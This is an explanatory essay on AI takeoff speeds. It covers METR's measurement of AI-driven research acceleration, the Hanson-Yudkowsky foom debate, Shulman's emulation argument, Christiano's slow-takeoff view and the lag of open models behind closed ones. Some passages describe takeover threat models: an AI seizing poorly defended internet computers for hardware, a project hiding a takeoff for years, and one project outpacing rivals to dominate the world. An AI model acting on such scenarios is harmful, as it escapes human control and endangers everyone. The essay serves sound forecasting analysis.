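The growth equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the output per unit of inference compute on those tasks, so greater efficiency is equivalent to more copies. Progress from adding copies alone eventually stalls because some tasks can only be done by people, while adding capabilities alone spreads the same chips over more tasks. An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and each has its own version of *r*.

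Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency by dividing its growth of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86. For capability, he uses METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work, which gives returns of 3.45. Both estimates of returns are very uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

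He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and 49 per cent produced an explosion. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the ranges only reflect how far existing estimates disagree. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 per cent of the simulations, which is a firmer result. If he is right, the advantage of copying is more likely to run short than the growth in what each copy can do. His model leaves out experiment compute, and it doesn't cover AI that could make each experiment more valuable by choosing research directions better than any person.

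### How forecasts treat copies

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, connects the number of copies to the supply of chips. In its model, more computing power and better algorithms let AI perform a larger share of tasks and let more AI workers run at once. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, links computing power, automation and investment across the whole economy in a similar way.

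In models of this kind, the copies can only work on automated tasks, so their value depends on the tasks that remain. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and the number of copies is unlimited. If extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another, output doubles, as in Amdahl's law. With the elasticity of 0.61 that *GATE* uses for tasks, output could rise almost sixfold, because people would move to the remaining half and extra work on the automated half would partly make up for the shortage there.

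*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, assumes similar bottlenecks. In March 2027 its fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a coding AI, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed, or 1.5 million programmers at normal speed. Yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without the AI. By Amdahl's law, a fourfold limit means a quarter of the work has not sped up.

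The scenario's rapid takeoff depends on how quickly superhuman AI programmers lead to AI that can automate all of AI research. A comment defending the argument on the newsletter Interconnects suggests that people without AI help might need about five years for this step. At four times the pace, it would take fifteen months. In the scenario it takes less, because the speed-up grows as AI takes over the rest of the work.

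In *State of play of AI progress*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert disputes the starting point. He expects AI to become more reliable at a very wide range of tasks, but not superhuman at a narrow one, and thinks AI programmers would face many of the constraints that human programmers face now. In December 2025, the team behind the scenario published a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier one, mainly because they expected smaller speed-ups before that point.

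### What developers and evaluators measured in autumn 2026

The most detailed evidence on actual speed-ups comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

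METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Most of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers. Anthropic withheld most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

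A faster pace doesn't by itself show that *r* is above 1. Progress also speeds up while AI is taking over more of the work. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. A new technique can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

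Figures for code are harder to interpret. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that this meant Anthropic's researchers were more than twice as productive, if the code was as good and as concise as before. If coding had been half their work and the other half a strict bottleneck, useful code could at most have doubled, so the eightfold increase suggests that either the bottleneck is fairly loose or much of the extra code is worth little. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

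OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how the company's researchers spend their time, how much they use agents, how many experiments they run and how the company's models score on a capability index. It says that coding agents are speeding up AI research but perform unevenly. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. By Amdahl's law, the parts of research that agents do less well will increasingly determine the overall pace.

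How widely a company uses AI is weaker evidence of a speed-up than how fast its models improve. Chan and colleagues write that Google reports using AI to varying degrees in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas. Such wide use is compatible with either a large speed-up or a small one.

AI has also had some success at producing and judging research ideas. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that solved an AI safety research problem better than human experts did, and others that in some situations predicted more accurately than experts which ideas would work. One automated pipeline generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where standards can be laxer than at the main conference. Chan and colleagues still judge that automation has not yet raised productivity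 enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching that level.

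## Whether one project pulls ahead or the whole economy speeds up

Even if AI research accelerates, a company gains a lasting lead only if its rivals can't get the same improvements soon afterwards. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky expected "foom", an AI's rapid self-improvement, to take weeks or hours. He wrote that most critics objected to the speed, while Hanson objected to the idea that it would be local, meaning confined to one project.

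### Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued that feedback makes a gradual takeoff unlikely, because it would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. He expected an AI rewriting its own algorithms to either stall or improve explosively. Similarly, the reaction in a nuclear pile fades if each neutron releases 0.9994 more on average and grows if each releases 1.0006. EURISKO, a 1980s program that could modify its own rules of thumb, made a few improvements and then stalled.

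The growth model that economists use for research allows for outcomes between a standstill and a takeoff within weeks. In this model, nine doublings of software quality take 10 to 76 months if returns to research effort are between 0.8 and 1.9.

*Hard Takeoff* adds two possible causes of a sudden jump: surplus hardware and insight. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that would need fifty years to make its planned changes on its existing hardware, but that could take over poorly defended computers on the internet or rent a larger cluster. Ten thousand times the computing power might speed up its progress only tenfold, but that would cut the fifty years to five, and every later improvement would run on all the new machines. As for insight, human and chimpanzee brains have similar anatomy, which he says "lightly suggests" that a few final changes can turn a mediocre design into a far better one. He also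 expects a jump when an AI understands the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the textbook.

Rivals could still catch up if the improvements spread, but *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* explains why they might not. Two AIs with different designs would store their knowledge in incompatible forms. Even two copies of one program might represent the idea of apples differently if they had learned about apples separately. Yudkowsky pointed out that people writing AI programs in 2008 sometimes obtained ready-made data but almost never ready-made knowledge. An AI could therefore improve its own code much more easily than it could sell the improvement to another AI, and human brains could hardly use the improvement at all.

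Yudkowsky thought that self-sufficiency would make a small lead more dangerous. Someone who invents a better battery today still needs a factory to make it, which gives competitors time to respond. A project with its own automated factories and digital researchers could use the invention at once. In *Total Nano Domination*, he imagines researchers running at ten thousand times human speed, for whom a lead of fifty minutes amounts to nearly a year of work. He used the scenario to show how races become less stable as projects depend less on suppliers, though he didn't expect this particular future, which requires factories that build things atom by atom.

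### Hanson's case for shared progress

Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video-conferencing. Hanson knew of no closer example of a project designed to improve itself, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have taken over the world, but thought this was because better software does too little to improve the people who write it.

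In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson argued that futurists consistently overestimate how self-sufficient future groups and machines will be. Small isolated groups become more capable over time but remain far behind groups that trade with the rest of the world. *Shared AI Wins* applies this to incompatible AI designs. New technologies usually begin in many forms (some early cars ran on steam) and then converge on a few standards. Developers can then build on one another's improvements, and those who start from scratch usually lose.

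By the end of the debate, Hanson had traced the disagreement to the relative importance of architecture, the basic design of a mind, and content, the many smaller parts and pieces of knowledge that fit into it. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and developers share it, the whole industry advances together. To race ahead, one project would need a rapid series of architectural discoveries that others couldn't copy. Twenty discoveries that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective. Hanson thought even this would be nowhere near enough to overtake the world, and he saw no sign of such a series in AI research.

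Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011, and LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists another exchange in 2017 about AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's program taught itself Go without studying human games and within days played better than any person. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for the power of architecture. Hanson answered that success at one game is little evidence of how many different parts a general intelligence needs.

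Large language models have since provided stronger evidence. In 2008 Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. Fairly simple networks trained on text have come much closer to it than that remark suggested. They are also general, as Yudkowsky expected, and one model can do thousands of different jobs. But they learn from a vast amount of human content. Most developers use versions of the same architecture, the transformer, and learn from one another's papers, products and former employees. Hanson has so far been more accurate than Yudkowsky about whether improvements spread between projects.

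### Emulations and the difference between fast and local

Brain emulations make a good test case because they can be copied and sped up even if they are no smarter than people. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson expects dozens of groups to start projects once a 1 per cent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. He thinks the first group to succeed is unlikely to be much more than a year ahead, because there are few plausible methods and news of its success would draw investment to rivals. It would spend its lead making emulations cheaper, then sell their labour because the revenue would be too large to refuse. Its owners would become extremely rich, and its country might become as dominant as Britain once was. But information would leak, competitors would catch up, and the world economy would settle into much faster growth.

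Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes the resulting society. Most workers are copies of a small number of unusually productive people, and a typical emulation thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human. The economy doubles roughly every month, yet competing firms and cities share the growth and nobody takes over. That rate is consistent with Hanson's 2008 view that past trends pointed to growth 100 to 1,000 times faster than today's. If the economy now doubles every twenty years, it would then double every one to ten weeks.

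Hanson's forecast extrapolates from only a few earlier jumps in growth, such as the arrival of farming and of industry. A review on Econlib (2016) accepted the technology for the sake of argument but still said his reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous". Even if the scenario is unlikely, it shows that a takeoff can be fast without being local. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting a gradual change, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. That fairly describes how he thinks inventions accumulate, but an economy that doubles every month still grows about 4,000-fold in a year.

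Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if foom took two years. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a project secret for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

The strongest challenge to Hanson's scenario came from Carl Shulman, who argued in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that emulations could produce a local takeoff too. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the leading project can copy its own engineers instead of hiring more, and its progress depends mainly on hardware. If *s* is the research done so far, *h* is the project's stock of hardware and *e* is the number of emulated researchers each unit can run, then

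d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

More research makes the emulations more efficient, so the same hardware runs more researchers. The equation by itself doesn't support Shulman's conclusion that a large enough stock of hardware would cause an intelligence explosion. Ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times as fast, but whether progress accelerates depends only on how *e* grows with *s*. Still, a project that suddenly had a thousand times its rivals' research capacity might pull ahead of them even without acceleration.

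Shulman thought a government would probably seize the technology and give the project much of the country's computing power. A private firm could raise money by selling music, games and books online without revealing that emulations had made them. It could also copy people chosen for their loyalty, an idea he later developed in his work on superorganisms. Hanson doubted that copies would stay loyal, since twins fight and ideological movements split into factions.

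Yudkowsky sided with Shulman, arguing that whoever has the cheapest emulations gets the cheapest research. Hanson replied that this overlooked opportunity cost. A firm that uses an emulated engineer for its own research gives up the fee it could have charged another firm. If rivals can rent the same engineers at the market price, that firm's research is no cheaper than theirs. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever money it needed.

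These arguments assume that the leader puts its best workers on the market. Shulman expected the leader to withhold them, because selling them would risk giving away the design and ending its monopoly. Rivals then couldn't rent equally good researchers at any price. Hanson would have to answer that competitors are too close behind for the leader to delay selling.

### Weaker versions first

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI could become far more capable than people without a sudden jump. Someone will probably build a slightly worse but already extremely useful AI before anyone builds one that can transform the world. The same reasoning applies to each digital advantage. AI workers that need constant supervision come before independent ones, and AI that makes researchers a little faster comes before AI that replaces them. Each version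 attracts investment and speeds up the next, so growth rises steeply but continuously.

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing 19 per cent a year, against about 3 per cent now. In a slow takeoff, people would live through a very visible boom before the most extreme changes, and no project would start out obscure.

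In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky replied that some technologies do little until they cross a threshold. Evolution improved primate brains gradually, but chimpanzees did not build a civilization a tenth as productive as ours. He also doubted that weaker AI would have time to raise output so much, since regulation would keep it out of large industries such as medicine and house-building. A much stronger AI could then appear before the four-year doubling.

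This second reply shows a weakness in Christiano's definition. The definition measures output, which depends on how quickly the world uses AI as well as on what AI can do. If AI's capability rose smoothly but customers were slow to adopt it, the takeoff could count as fast under this definition even though capability never jumped.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one forecast they disagreed on: whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. This is modest evidence that progress can be faster than Christiano expected. But the two companies announced their results within days of each other, which fits poorly with a local takeoff, in which one project pulls ahead of the rest.

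### Trust and adoption

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives more general reasons to expect slow adoption. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing useful applications and adopting them are separate processes, each with its own speed. Electric motors brought factories limited benefits for decades, until owners redesigned their buildings and working practices around them.

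Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital needs evidence that a system works on its own patients, and somebody has to be liable when it fails. One widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. Self-driving cars need testing on real roads, which takes time however fast their software runs. Writing about emulations in 2008, Hanson allowed for similar delays of months or years while regulators approved them and customers reorganized their work.

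Shulman's scenario suggests a reply, because its leading project uses its emulations for its own research. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's approval or a customer's trust for this. It can try a new model on the day training finishes, and a failed experiment usually wastes computing time rather than killing a patient. By August 2026, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision.

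Slow adoption is a better argument against a sudden change in the economy than against a takeoff inside an AI company. It still matters to the company, because sales help pay for its chips and a large lead in research doesn't immediately give it factories, medicines or weapons. Even in Yudkowsky's story about self-copying factories, a one-week lead might be too short to design and build the means of governing the world.

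### How large the leads are

The best-measured gap is between closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI compared them for every day from January to late May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the best open model available that day. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be higher. In an earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, the average was three months.

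Other estimates are somewhat larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for cybersecurity and a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a separate cybersecurity estimate from Britain's AI safety institute.

| Area | Date of estimate | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
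| General capability | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General capability | May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter test) |
| Cybersecurity (British institute) | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The general figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise judges closed models more robust than open models with similar scores. It also predicts that Chinese developers of open models will run short of money first, and that the shortage would show in their models' abilities three to nine months later.

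The leading closed developers are closer to one another. In Epoch AI's data from May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. The uncertainty in each score is larger than the differences between them, so their order isn't clear. The best open model in the data, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152.

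All of these comparisons leave out models that companies don't release. Epoch AI notes that leading labs sometimes hold back their most capable systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data include an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind, but no overall score for it. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival that seems to be four months behind is really seven months behind. Unreleased models also matter most for Shulman's argument, because competitors can't rent them.

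A lead of a few months would matter much more during a takeoff than it does now. In the worked example of a software intelligence explosion, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If a second company followed the same path four months behind, the leader's software would be 1.8 times as good as the follower's after four months, and 23 times as good by the time the leader had completed nine doublings. To keep the gap at 1.8 times, the follower would have to cut its lag to about two weeks by then.

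Some of the ways companies learn from each other would be hard to speed up that much. Hiring a rival's engineer takes months, and a company can't study a rival's product until it is released. But copying can also destroy a lead, because anyone who stole the leader's weights would have its best researcher the same day and could run as many copies as their chips allowed.
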